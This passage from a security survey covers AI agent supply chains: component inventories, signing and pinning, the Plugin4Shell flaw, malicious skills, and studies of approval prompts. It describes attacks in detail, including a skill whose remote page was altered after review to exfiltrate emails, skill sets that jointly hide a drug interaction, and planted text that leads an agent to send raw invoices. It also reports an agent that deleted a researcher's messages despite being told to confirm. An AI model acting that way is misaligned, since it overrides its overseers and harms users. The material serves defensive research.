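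TAIBOM gives each dataset, program and model a signed record that contains a hash and links to the records it depends on. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, the developers can follow the links to every model they trained on it. A signature doesn't show that the data was sound to begin with.

Safronov and colleagues have not worked out how to withdraw trust from everything that depends on a component after someone finds a problem with it. Signing very large datasets is also slow, so they suggest signing samples instead, though this could miss changes outside the samples.

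Bhardwaj compared seven tools and proposals for securing agent skills, and only SkillFortify produced a full SBOM. On Bhardwaj's benchmark, SkillFortify detected about 93% of the malicious skills with no false alarms. The benchmark tested its scanner but did not check whether its SBOMs were complete.

### Can software find an agent's components?

Wang and colleagues argue that an inventory should include links as well as components. In their example, a program contains a research agent that can search the web and an operations agent that can send email. The research agent can hand work to the operations agent, and the two share a memory. A list of components would include both agents and both tools, but without the links it would not show that text from a web page could reach the agent that sends email, or that the email tool requires approval.

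They ran AgentFlow and three existing inventory generators on 100 real projects from GitHub:

| Generator | Agents found | Prompts found | Tools and skills found | Memories found | Links between agents and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drako | 141 | 275 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Trusera | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cisco | 17 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| AgentFlow | 784 | 434 | 565 | 37 | 403 |

Trusera's inventories were the longest, with 3,615 entries, but most of these were models, software packages and similar items. A long inventory can therefore contain almost nothing about what the agents can do.

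These are counts, so they don't show what share of the real components each generator found or how many entries were wrong. Wang and colleagues designed both AgentFlow and the categories in the comparison. Still, none of the three existing generators found any links between agents and tools, a serious gap however accurate AgentFlow is.

A related test gives some idea of that accuracy. AgentFlow used its links to search for places where text in a prompt could influence a powerful tool, and it reported such risks in 238 of 5,399 projects. Two of the researchers checked 100 reports by hand and found 73 correct. In most of the others, AgentFlow had traced the path of the text correctly but overestimated what the tool could do. The researchers also found missed risks in 9 of 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report.

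AgentFlow analyzes only Python programs that use one of five common frameworks. It can miss tools that a program adds while running, and Wang and colleagues did not design it for finished products such as Claude Code.

Hao and Tan tested how much detail an inventory needs before software can find security mistakes in it. They made two versions of each of three MCP servers and looked for four kinds of mistake, including a recipient field that accepts any address and a tool description that contains instructions on where the model should send data.

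The rule-based software found none of the 12 mistakes when it had only a list of components. It still found none when the list included the format of each tool's arguments, because the format can show that a field accepts any text, but not that the field controls where data goes. When the list also marked risky fields, safeguards and logging, the software found all 12 mistakes, but it raised false alarms in 9 of the 12 cases without a mistake. The first two results were nearly guaranteed, because those lists lacked information the software's rules needed.

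No static list was enough to detect two further problems: private data moving from one tool to another, and text in an image changing a tool call. Detecting these requires a record of what the agent did.

Hao and Tan also calculate a risk score from each inventory:

residual risk = exposure × (1 − control coverage).

Exposure is a count of the server's sensitive features, weighted by the researchers, and control coverage is the share of that exposure that has safeguards. Improvements to the document server raised its coverage from 0.125 to 0.70, so its risk score fell from 18 × 0.875 = 15.75 to 18 × 0.30 = 5.40. But the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 8.3% to 25.0%. The rise may be due to chance, because the test had only 36 runs, and attacks on the other two servers succeeded less often. It is still a good reason not to treat a better inventory score as proof of a safer agent.

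### Which duties are binding

| Rule | Who it applies to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices for the EU market | An SBOM in the technical documentation, from 11 December 2027 |
| US medical-device law | Makers of devices that meet the law's definition of a "cyber device" | An SBOM with the application to sell the device, since March 2023 |
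| US connected-vehicle rule | Importers and manufacturers who file a declaration under the rule | Records of supply-chain checks, which may include an SBOM, if the government asks |
| US federal procurement | Companies that sell software to the government | No general SBOM requirement, but individual agencies can ask for one |
| 2026 minimum elements and G7 list | Anyone | Nothing: both are voluntary |

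The Cyber Resilience Act has the widest reach. Under the text adopted in 2024, most duties, including the SBOM, apply from December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level dependencies, so a manufacturer could comply with a list that omits the compression library from the earlier example.

US procurement rules have become looser. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that agencies previously had to collect security attestations from suppliers and, where appropriate, SBOMs under White House memoranda. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew those memoranda and left agencies to decide according to risk. Radanliev and colleagues overstate the current requirement when they describe SBOMs as compulsory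 for anyone who wants to work with the federal government.

Medical devices are the main exception in the US. The regulator may refuse even to consider an application with a deficient SBOM.

Some of the documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk AI systems overlaps with the G7 list, though the Act doesn't use the list itself. Morgan Lewis expects large buyers to start asking for AI inventories in contracts, which could make the voluntary list effectively mandatory for their suppliers. But a supplier could satisfy such a contract without listing an agent's instructions or permissions, unless the buyer asked for them separately.

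### Hosted models, changing tools and unread lists

Many agents use a model that runs on its developer's servers, so the buyer has no copy to hash. Chu suggests that the developer issue a certificate tying the model's name to a specific version of the service, much as a web certificate ties a domain to a key. The buyer would then know which version the developer claims to be running. If the developer changed the model without changing the version, the certificate would still look valid.

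Other online services raise a similar problem, because their operators may change them many times a day. CISA warns that sending a new SBOM after every change could overwhelm the supplier and the customer. It suggests that customers fetch a snapshot when they need one, though it may soon be out of date.

An agent's tools can change even when its own code does not. An MCP server that at first could only read files may later be able to delete them. Users can also connect a new server long after the developer made the SBOM. To stay accurate, an inventory would have to record such changes as they happen. *AgentRiskBOM* makes it easier to compare successive inventories, so that automated checks can flag a new tool or a missing approval step before a release. This helps with the developer's changes, but less with servers that users add later.

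Some inventories are poor from the start. Radanliev and colleagues cite a review of 50 SBOMs for open-source software, none of which met the 2021 minimum. Two-fifths lacked version information, so someone searching them could find a flawed library but not whether the program had an affected version. CISA says better tools have greatly improved SBOM data since 2021. That may be true of ordinary software, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the tools for agents still need much improvement.

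An accurate inventory is useful only if someone searches it. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group acknowledges that an SBOM for AI is not sufficient by itself, and wants organizations to connect it to vulnerability scanners. But if 95% of the resulting alerts are irrelevant, people will probably start ignoring them.

Radanliev and colleagues try to reduce irrelevant alerts by recording which components actually run and under what restrictions. Their system uses this record to determine whether a flaw is exploitable and produces a signed VEX statement. In simulated agent systems, it raised up to 42% fewer false alarms than matching SBOMs against lists of known flaws. Including AI components such as models and prompts changed the verdict in 31% of the cases that involved them. The researchers present these results as evidence that the method is feasible, not as a measure of its accuracy in real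 companies.

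## Verifying that the reviewed component is the one that runs

An inventory can be accurate on the day someone writes it and still not match what the agent loads. Between the programmer and the agent, a component passes through several hands, and each of the usual checks covers only part of the route. For the file server in the invoice assistant, the route looks like this:

| Stage | Check | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
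|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Build provenance, a record of how a build service made the file | Which source code and which service produced it | The source is malicious, or an attacker controls the service |
| Signing | The maker's signature | The key holder signed exactly this file | Someone changed the code before the maker signed it |
| Publication | The registry's login | The upload came from the maker's account | A thief or a new owner controls the account |
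| Review | A scanner or a person reads the files | The reviewer found nothing harmful in this version | The reviewer missed something, or the harm lies outside the package |
| Installation | A comparison with the pinned hash | This is the version the reviewer read | The component fetches more content later |
| Loading | The same comparison at each start | Nobody has changed the files since | The same |
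| Update | All of these again | The new version passed too | The agent updated itself without the checks |

### SolarWinds and the build server

The malicious code in the SolarWinds attack carried a genuine signature because the attackers inserted it before the company's usual signing step. They had placed a program on SolarWinds' build server, the machine that turns source code into the finished product. Whenever the server built the company's Orion software, the program replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original. A reviewer reading the stored source code would not have found the backdoor.

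Build provenance, a record of how software was built, is meant to cover this gap. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open standard, grades how far a user can rely on that record. At the first level, the record only has to exist, and the maker could have written anything in it. At the second, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At the third, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the code it is building, so a malicious build script can't forge the record.

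A related framework, in-toto, covers the whole sequence of steps. The project's owner signs a plan that names each step and who may carry it out. Whoever carries out a step signs the hashes of the files that went in and the files that came out. The user's software then checks that the files leaving one step are the ones entering the next. If a source file's hash changed between leaving the repository and the start of the build, the check fails.

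This would have exposed the swap at SolarWinds only if the build server had accurately recorded the files it compiled, and the attackers controlled that server. A safer check is to have a second, independent service build the same source and then compare the two results, because attackers would have to compromise both build systems. The comparison works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces exactly the same file. Many builds aren't reproducible, sometimes only because the build process writes the date into the file.

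Provenance helps less with the parts specific to agents. A skill is mostly text that nobody compiles, so its provenance is little more than a link to a version in a repository. Training is a model's equivalent of a build, and repeating a large run to compare hashes would be far too expensive.

### Signing with a login

Makers who sign their own files have to guard a secret key for years, and many small projects never start. Sigstore, a free public signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a login:

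1. The maker, or the maker's build service, logs in with an existing account.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to a newly made key and expires after about ten minutes.
3. The maker's software signs the file's hash and throws the key away.
4. Sigstore enters the signature in a public log that nobody can quietly edit.
5. The user's software checks the signature, the account name, and whether the log entry dates from those ten minutes.

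The account name in step 5 matters most because anyone, including the author of a malicious skill, can open an account and get a valid signature. The user therefore has to know in advance which account should have signed. Someone who takes over the right account can also sign, but the real maker may notice the signature in the log.

Signed hashes can also verify model files. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released software that hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. A program that checks the files against the signed manifest before loading the model can detect an altered, missing or added file.

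### Pins

Pinning a component allows only one version to run, whereas a signature check accepts any version the maker signs, including those released after the review. For a skill or plugin in a Git repository, the pin is usually a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of the files. Pinning also blocks security fixes until someone reviews the new version and updates the pin, which may be why so few people do it.

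*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. Of the 2,871 that depended on other software, 2,830 left at least one dependency unpinned. The behaviour of such a skill can therefore change without its author editing it. In 75 cases, a dependency came from a web host that an outsider might be able to take over.

Pinning is harder for MCP servers that run on someone else's computer, because the user has no files to hash. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared the published versions of 8,900 servers in the protocol's public registry. Between versions, 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. Most of these changes may be harmless, since the figure includes reworded descriptions. But 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name, and the protocol doesn't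 notify clients that have already installed a server when this happens.

The registry doesn't record the servers' tool definitions, so nobody can use it to check whether a tool has changed. A client can keep its own hash of the tool definitions it approved and ask for a new review when the hash changes. This would catch a new `delete_file` tool or new instructions hidden in an existing tool's description, but not a server that starts copying files to a third party without changing its tool definitions.

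### Plugin4Shell

Pinning a plugin to a commit protects users only if the agent enforces the pin. *Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 disclosure by the security firm AIR, describes the same failure to do so in four coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned commit but installed whatever it received without checking that the two matched. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore substitute different code, and the agent would still report a clean install of the pinned version.

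The attack could work even if the user had chosen a trusted marketplace and a plugin that someone had reviewed and pinned. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), GitHub's documentation described pinned installs as immune to later changes in the repository. The attack needed no click from the user, but it did require control of the plugin's repository, through a dishonest author, a stolen account or a change of owner. AIR reports that this is not rare. In an earlier investigation, it found 925 skills whose repositories had been open to takeover, with 134,000 agents affected.

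The repair is short. As Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains, the agent has to look up which commit is actually on the disk and stop if it doesn't match the pin. AIR told the vendors in June, and by 27 September they had responded as follows:

| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR checked in August |
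| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it for most users |

The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 didn't mention the repair, so users who relied on them to judge the update's urgency had no reason to install it quickly.

AIR argues that no marketplace could have fully solved the problem, because the agent interprets the pin. This supports a general rule that the last program to handle the files before they run should check the files themselves rather than the request for them. Repeating the check at each start also catches changes made after installation, for example by another program on the same computer.

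### A skill that changed after review

Three months earlier, AIR had shown that a component can do harm even if its own files never change (The Hacker News, 2026). AIR published a skill, supposedly for building landing pages with a Google design tool. All the scanners AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, marked it safe. AIR had written the skill so that the agent would follow setup instructions on a web page AIR controlled. At first, that page led to the tool's real documentation.

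After people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page. The new instructions had the agent run a script that sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents this way. Nobody has confirmed that number, and AIR had an interest in reporting a large one because it was about to launch its own skill marketplace.

The scanners examined the files in the package, which never contained the harmful instructions. A check against a pinned version of the package would also have passed every time. Anthropic's documentation had already warned that skills that fetch outside pages are risky because the pages can change after someone has vetted the skill.

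The skill also looked popular because AIR had got it accepted into a repository with about 36,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, and the skill appeared to share them. Even a skill's own stars are poor evidence that it is safe. On the marketplace where Pandey and colleagues could compare skills by popularity, 5.8% of skills in the least popular group they sampled showed signs of malice, compared with 6.6% in the most popular.

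A review therefore has to cover remote content as well:

1. The reviewer saves a copy of every page and file that the component tells the agent to fetch, and pins each one by its hash.
2. When the agent needs the page, its software supplies the saved copy, or fetches the live page and compares the hash.
3. If the hash differs, the agent doesn't see the new page until someone has reviewed it.

Documentation pages change often, sometimes only in an advertisement or a date, so comparing live pages with the saved copy would raise many false alarms. Supplying the saved copy instead avoids these alarms, but its instructions slowly go out of date. Neither method works for a skill that reads the day's news, so its operator has to treat what the skill fetches as untrusted data.

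### How many skills are malicious?

Estimates from 2026 of the share of agent skills that are malicious range from well under 1% to about 17%, mostly because they measure different things. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, applied the strictest standard, counting a skill only if it misbehaved in a sandbox and two researchers then agreed that the behaviour was deliberate. *Technical Report* (2026) and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describe large scans in which people reviewed only some of the flagged skills. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites two early counts by other firms of skills on ClawHub, the main marketplace for the agent OpenClaw. Pandey and colleagues used a score from a language model.

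| Source | Skills examined | Counted as malicious | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from two registries, in January | 157 (0.16%) | A search for suspicious patterns left 4,287, sandbox runs left 762, and two people reviewed those |
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | OpenClaw skills from the first few weeks | About 17% | The firm's own analysis |
| Koi Security, cited by Unit 42 | ClawHub | 341 | The firm's investigation of one campaign |
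| *Technical Report* | An archive of ClawHub | 76 | People confirmed some of the skills a scanner had flagged, and counted copies separately |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills* | 134,934 from three marketplaces | 82 that hid their purpose | People reviewed a sample of the skills a detector had flagged |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 from two marketplaces, in July and August | 338 (5.4%), of which 132 were only "suspicious" | A model's score |

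Two of these studies covered the same marketplace, skillsmp. Liu and colleagues confirmed 136 malicious skills among 73,193 there, or 0.19%. Pandey and colleagues found signs of malice in 260 of 3,947, or 6.6%, about 35 times the share. The share of malicious skills may have risen in the half year between the studies, but different definitions probably explain much of the gap. About a third of the skills with signs of malice in the later study were hacking tools openly published as such, which a security tester might want. The earlier study would have missed any skill that matched none of its patterns or showed no malicious behavior in the sandbox.

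The difference matters to someone who installs 20 skills. If each one is malicious with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^20,

which is 3% for *p* = 0.16% and 67% for *p* = 5.4%. Real users don't pick skills at random, and neither rate comes from a random sample of what they install, so the true risk could lie outside this range.

Pandey and colleagues built the scanner they were testing and do not report how many of its alarms were correct. They read 140 randomly chosen skills that it had passed and found no missed threats. If a share *m* of the passed skills were malicious, the chance of finding none in 140 would be (1 − *m*)^140, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 2.1%. They can therefore be fairly confident that no more than about 2.1% of the passed skills were malicious. Even so, the scanner could have missed about 125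 threats among the 5,971 skills it passed, compared with the 338 skills it flagged.

A few campaigns dominate all these numbers. One actor was behind 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Of the 703 malicious skills that *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected from the wild, 607 included instructions for the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite first. AIR's test skill used the same trick. A rule against installing anything a reviewer hasn't pinned would therefore stop most known malicious skills, though attackers would presumably change their methods if the rule became common.

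The large 2026 surveys of MCP servers counted weaknesses, which an honest author may have left by accident. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers and flagged a serious weakness in 11.1%. A manual check found that only 56% of the sampled alarms of all kinds were correct, and adjusting for errors lowers the 11.1% to about 7.6%. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports 68 vulnerabilities found in tests of 414 running servers reachable from the internet. Of the 640 servers the researchers had confirmed, 41.6% disappeared within three days, so such a server may be gone soon after it is reviewed.

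### Harmless separately, harmful together

Suppose a doctor's AI assistant has three skills for checking prescriptions. The first extracts the patient's history and marks recently stopped drugs as less important. The second lowers the severity rating of interactions involving those drugs. The third leaves low-priority alerts out of the summary. A careful developer could defend each choice, but together they hide a dangerous interaction with a recently stopped drug that is still in the patient's body.

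Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, built 213 cases of this kind by modifying real skills from ClawHub. Language models devised the changes, sent each altered skill to a scanner separately, and ran the whole set on an ordinary request. Three people then checked every case. The researchers kept a case only if each skill passed the scanner on its own, the skills together caused harm, and undoing any one change removed the harm.

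They ran the cases on three agent systems with eight models, and the attacks succeeded 89.4% of the time on average. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.6 (76.5%) and highest against Qwen 3 72B (97.1%). These rates are high partly because the researchers had discarded attacks that failed, so the rates don't measure how often such attacks happen or how often a new one would work.

The scanner results are more informative, because four of the five scanners played no part in choosing the cases:

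| What the scanner examined | Original skills passed | Altered skills passed |
|---|---|---|
| One skill at a time (five scanners) | 91.3% to 96.8% | 86.6% to 94.3% |
| The whole set together (three scanners) | 82.7% to 88.2% | 81.7% to 83.0% |

Scanning the skills as a set barely helped. One scanner passed the same share of altered sets as original ones, so its verdicts gave no sign of the attack. In cases with three skills, undoing a single change cut the attack's success rate to between 13% and 18%, so a reviewer who finds and undoes one change can usually stop the attack.

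Zhu and colleagues then asked a model more specific questions. It had to summarize what each skill does and under what conditions, work out what the skills would do in sequence, and imagine a request for which the result would be unsafe. This lowered the share of attacks that got through by more than 30 percentage points when each skill built on the previous one's output, but it helped less when the skills contributed separate pieces to the final answer.

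The attacker has to control at least two skills on the same agent. This is plausible because people often install a whole suite from one publisher with a single approval. Signature and pin checks would all pass, because every file is exactly what its publisher released.

Reviewers therefore need to approve sets of skills as well as single ones, and to review a set again when someone adds a skill to it. They can't examine every combination, because 20 skills form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. They could start with skills from the same publisher and skills that regularly handle the same task. For important tasks, it may be easier to check the result. A separate program could compare the patient's full drug list with an interaction database and add any severe warning to the summary, regardless of how the skills had changed the summary.

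### Verified components that can do too much

Verification confirms which component runs, but a component that is exactly what its maker intended can still be dangerous. Pandey and colleagues scored skills separately for malice and for exposure, the damage a skill could do with the access it uses. Among the skills with high or critical exposure, 315 showed malice and 1,306 did not, so a reviewer who checks only for malice would pass the larger group without comment.

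Half of the skills could apparently run shell commands, which let a program do almost anything the user can. The study also found 397 skills that could both read credentials and send data over the network, and 628 with all three parts of the lethal trifecta. These last two groups are small enough for a marketplace to have people read every skill in them.

Skill authors can list the tools a skill uses in an `allowed-tools` field. Despite its name, the field leaves all other tools available in at least one major agent and only removes the approval prompts for the listed ones. Authors filled it in for only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable headers, and 457 of those entries left out something the skill could do. Pandey and colleagues suggest that an independent assessor instead write the description from the files and sign it together with the hash of the version examined. They haven't built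 such a system, and an assessor could miss things too.

The operator still has to set the real limits outside the component. A skill that designs landing pages needs only to write to one project folder and reach one design service. If AIR's skill had run in a sandbox with only that access, the script from the altered page could not have read the user's other files. The script might still have sent something to AIR, because an operator who mistook the fake setup site for Google's would have added it to the permitted addresses.

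## What people see and approve

Many of the protections described so far leave some decisions to a person, who may have to approve a wider policy, endorse an untrusted file or accept a new version of a component. The protection then depends on that person's answer, which depends partly on what the screen shows.

People use an agent's interface to make decisions, usually by answering an approval prompt, and to see what state the system is in, for example whether the agent has read anything untrusted. Phone and browser makers have tried to support both for years, with mixed results.

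### Phones, browsers and the padlock

In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions just before installing it, and the user could accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users that year and watched another 25 in a laboratory. In each group, only 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory group, 42% didn't know that permissions existed. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allow.

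Most survey respondents said they had once cancelled an installation because of its permissions. In the laboratory, where the researchers could ask for details, only 20% of participants could describe doing so. People, including those who use agents, may therefore overstate their own caution.

Browser warnings have worked better. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* recorded how people responded to more than 25 million of them. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. When the browser couldn't verify a site's certificate, Firefox users continued a third of the time and Chrome users 70%, according to Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings*. The design of the warnings may explain part of this gap, but the two browsers may also have attracted different users.

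Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to make the safe choice more prominent, and the share of users who took it rose by nearly 30 percentage points. The redesign also aimed to make the warning easy to understand, but failed. A prompt can therefore steer people to the safe answer without informing them, but only if the software knows which answer is safe. If an agent's software knows that, it could often refuse the call without asking anyone.

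The padlock in a browser's address bar was a status display showing that the connection was encrypted and that the site's certificate matched its domain. Many people took it to mean that the site was honest, which the browser had not checked. A fraudulent site on a lookalike domain could meet both conditions and show the padlock too. Google replaced Chrome's padlock with a neutral settings icon in 2023.

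### What the 93% figure shows

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Researchers, including Parkinson and colleagues, often cite the figure that users approved 93% of these prompts. It comes from one sentence in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from early 2026 that gives no sample size or period and doesn't separate risky requests from routine ones. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

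Neither figure shows that people approve requests carelessly. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of all requests. The figures also leave out requests that users have chosen not to see. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had turned permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

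A more informative test is to plant a dangerous request and see who refuses it. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published the result to promote auto mode, its replacement for most prompts. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But low stakes can't easily explain why they refused less often as a session went on, because the stakes stayed the same.

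Surveys suggest that many developers know they are not reading every permission request. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions, allowing more than one answer. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. This caution is sensible against accidental damage but protects less well against theft, because read-only access can still give an agent private data, which is one part of the lethal trifecta.

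In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code later may not reveal the problem, since a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or concerning practices approved actions without close review more often than others did. Heavy users of agents may both approve more actions and hear about more incidents, but the survey can't confirm this.

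### Letting people write the rules in advance

People who tire of prompts could instead decide in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August with 113 people in the US who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, actions nobody had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

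The experiment compared three designs:

- *Approve each action.* The person allowed or refused all 18.
- *Automatic review.* A model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all the overreach, to the person.
- *Own rules.* The person first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

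| | Approve each action | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Overreach actions that people approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules got the weakest protection. The difference in overreach between them and people who approved each action was statistically reliable, but the difference between them and people who used automatic review was not, after correction for multiple comparisons. People who wrote rules saw about seven fewer prompts than those who approved each action, but the difference in total time was small enough to be due to chance.

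Every design blocked few useful actions. People who had to approve each action blocked 5.9% of the useful ones, and those with automatic review blocked 3.1%. In the group with its own rules, "never" rules blocked 11 of 385 useful actions, not counting any that people refused at a prompt.

The rules were weak mainly because people used them to postpone decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, 133 did so because someone approved them at a prompt. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never" for private information, although that rule would have blocked only overreach. People couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, so "ask" was a reasonable choice.

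People also approved actions they had recently ruled out. Before the simulated day began, participants answered questions about particular actions. In 56 cases, someone in the group with its own rules had said the assistant should never take an action and later got a prompt about it. They approved the action in 24 of those cases.

People who wrote their own rules may have approved so many requests because they felt already protected, but Yan's data can't confirm this, since the designs differed in several ways and each person in this group saw only the requests their own rules sent back to them. Overreach is not always harmful. Nearly everyone in all three groups let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. But of the 23 people with their own rules who got a prompt about private messages, 17 let the assistant read them, compared with 12 of the 34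 people asked to approve each action. The messages in the experiment were invented, and participants might guard their own more closely.

All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling says little about how well a design protects people.

A real product would also need software to sort tools into the four categories. Yan built a version that uses a model to read each tool's description. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to a forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Yan didn't test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions, which might get through more often.

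Yan suggests that software could learn from repeated answers. If someone keeps approving messages to one person, the software could propose a rule that allows messages to that person and still asks about everyone else. But Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A rule based on approvals given out of fatigue would make them permanent. Repeated refusals would be a safer basis for a rule, because a mistaken rule would block an action instead of allowing one.

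### Showing what an action would complete

Even an attentive person can't judge a request if important facts are missing from it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Planted text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the user has approved the recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The request breaks the user's instruction only because the agent put the raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

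Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
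| Also the user's instruction and a log of earlier events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. It highlighted the earlier events that supported this, which people could open to check.

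Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organizing the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted estimate ranges from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so the extra benefit could be zero. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with both the log and the consequence statement.

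The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short description. At 33 seconds each, a hundred prompts would take 55 minutes. Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers an unusual reason to stay alert. People who see one unsafe request a month would probably miss a larger share of them.

The consequence statement comes from a monitor that records which files the agent used to make each new file. If a file comes from *k* inputs, its recorded ancestry *L* satisfies

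*L*(new file) ⊇ *L*(input 1) ∪ … ∪ *L*(input *k*),

which means that it includes the ancestry of every input. Like the integrity labels described earlier, this errs on the side of caution, because a file may inherit a sensitive ancestor without containing any of its text. The monitor compares the result with the user's instruction and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown.

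The monitor can also block a call without asking anyone. In simulated attacks on two small models, blocking calls that the monitor marked as violations or "unknown" reduced runs with an unsafe action from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model, and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. When records were incomplete, the monitor returned "unknown" more often, and completion of legitimate work fell to 76.7%.

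These rates aren't directly comparable with the volunteers' decisions because the two tests used different cases. But if software can detect a violation, there is little reason to let a person approve it by mistake.

### A poor prompt and a better one

Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on one line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Some give no context and just ask whether to allow the action. A short command may also hide its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

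For the auditor's file, a prompt that supports a real decision would differ from a poor one like this:

| Part | Poor prompt | Better prompt | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Run `send_email`? | Sends a file made from raw invoice rows | Hossain and colleagues tested it together with the other facts |
| Recipient | Missing | The auditor's name and full address | Showing the exact arguments reduced unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 43.3%, though the groups were small |
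| The user's instruction | Missing | "Summary totals only" | Tested together with the other facts |
| Data that led to the action | Missing | The files behind the attachment, and the vendor's note the agent had just read | Tested together with the other facts, mainly for the history of the file |
| Reversibility | Missing | Nobody can recall the file once it has gone | Salerno and colleagues recommend showing it but haven't tested it |

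Software outside the model should fill in the approval prompt from its own record of the calls, because a model fooled by planted text might describe the attachment as a summary. The approval should cover only the exact call shown on the screen, so that the agent can't change the recipient afterwards.

The system must also prevent the agent from going ahead until it gets an answer. Yan recalls a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway, and didn't stop when told to. The agent had been instructed to ask, but there was no enforcement point to block the deletions until the researcher replied.

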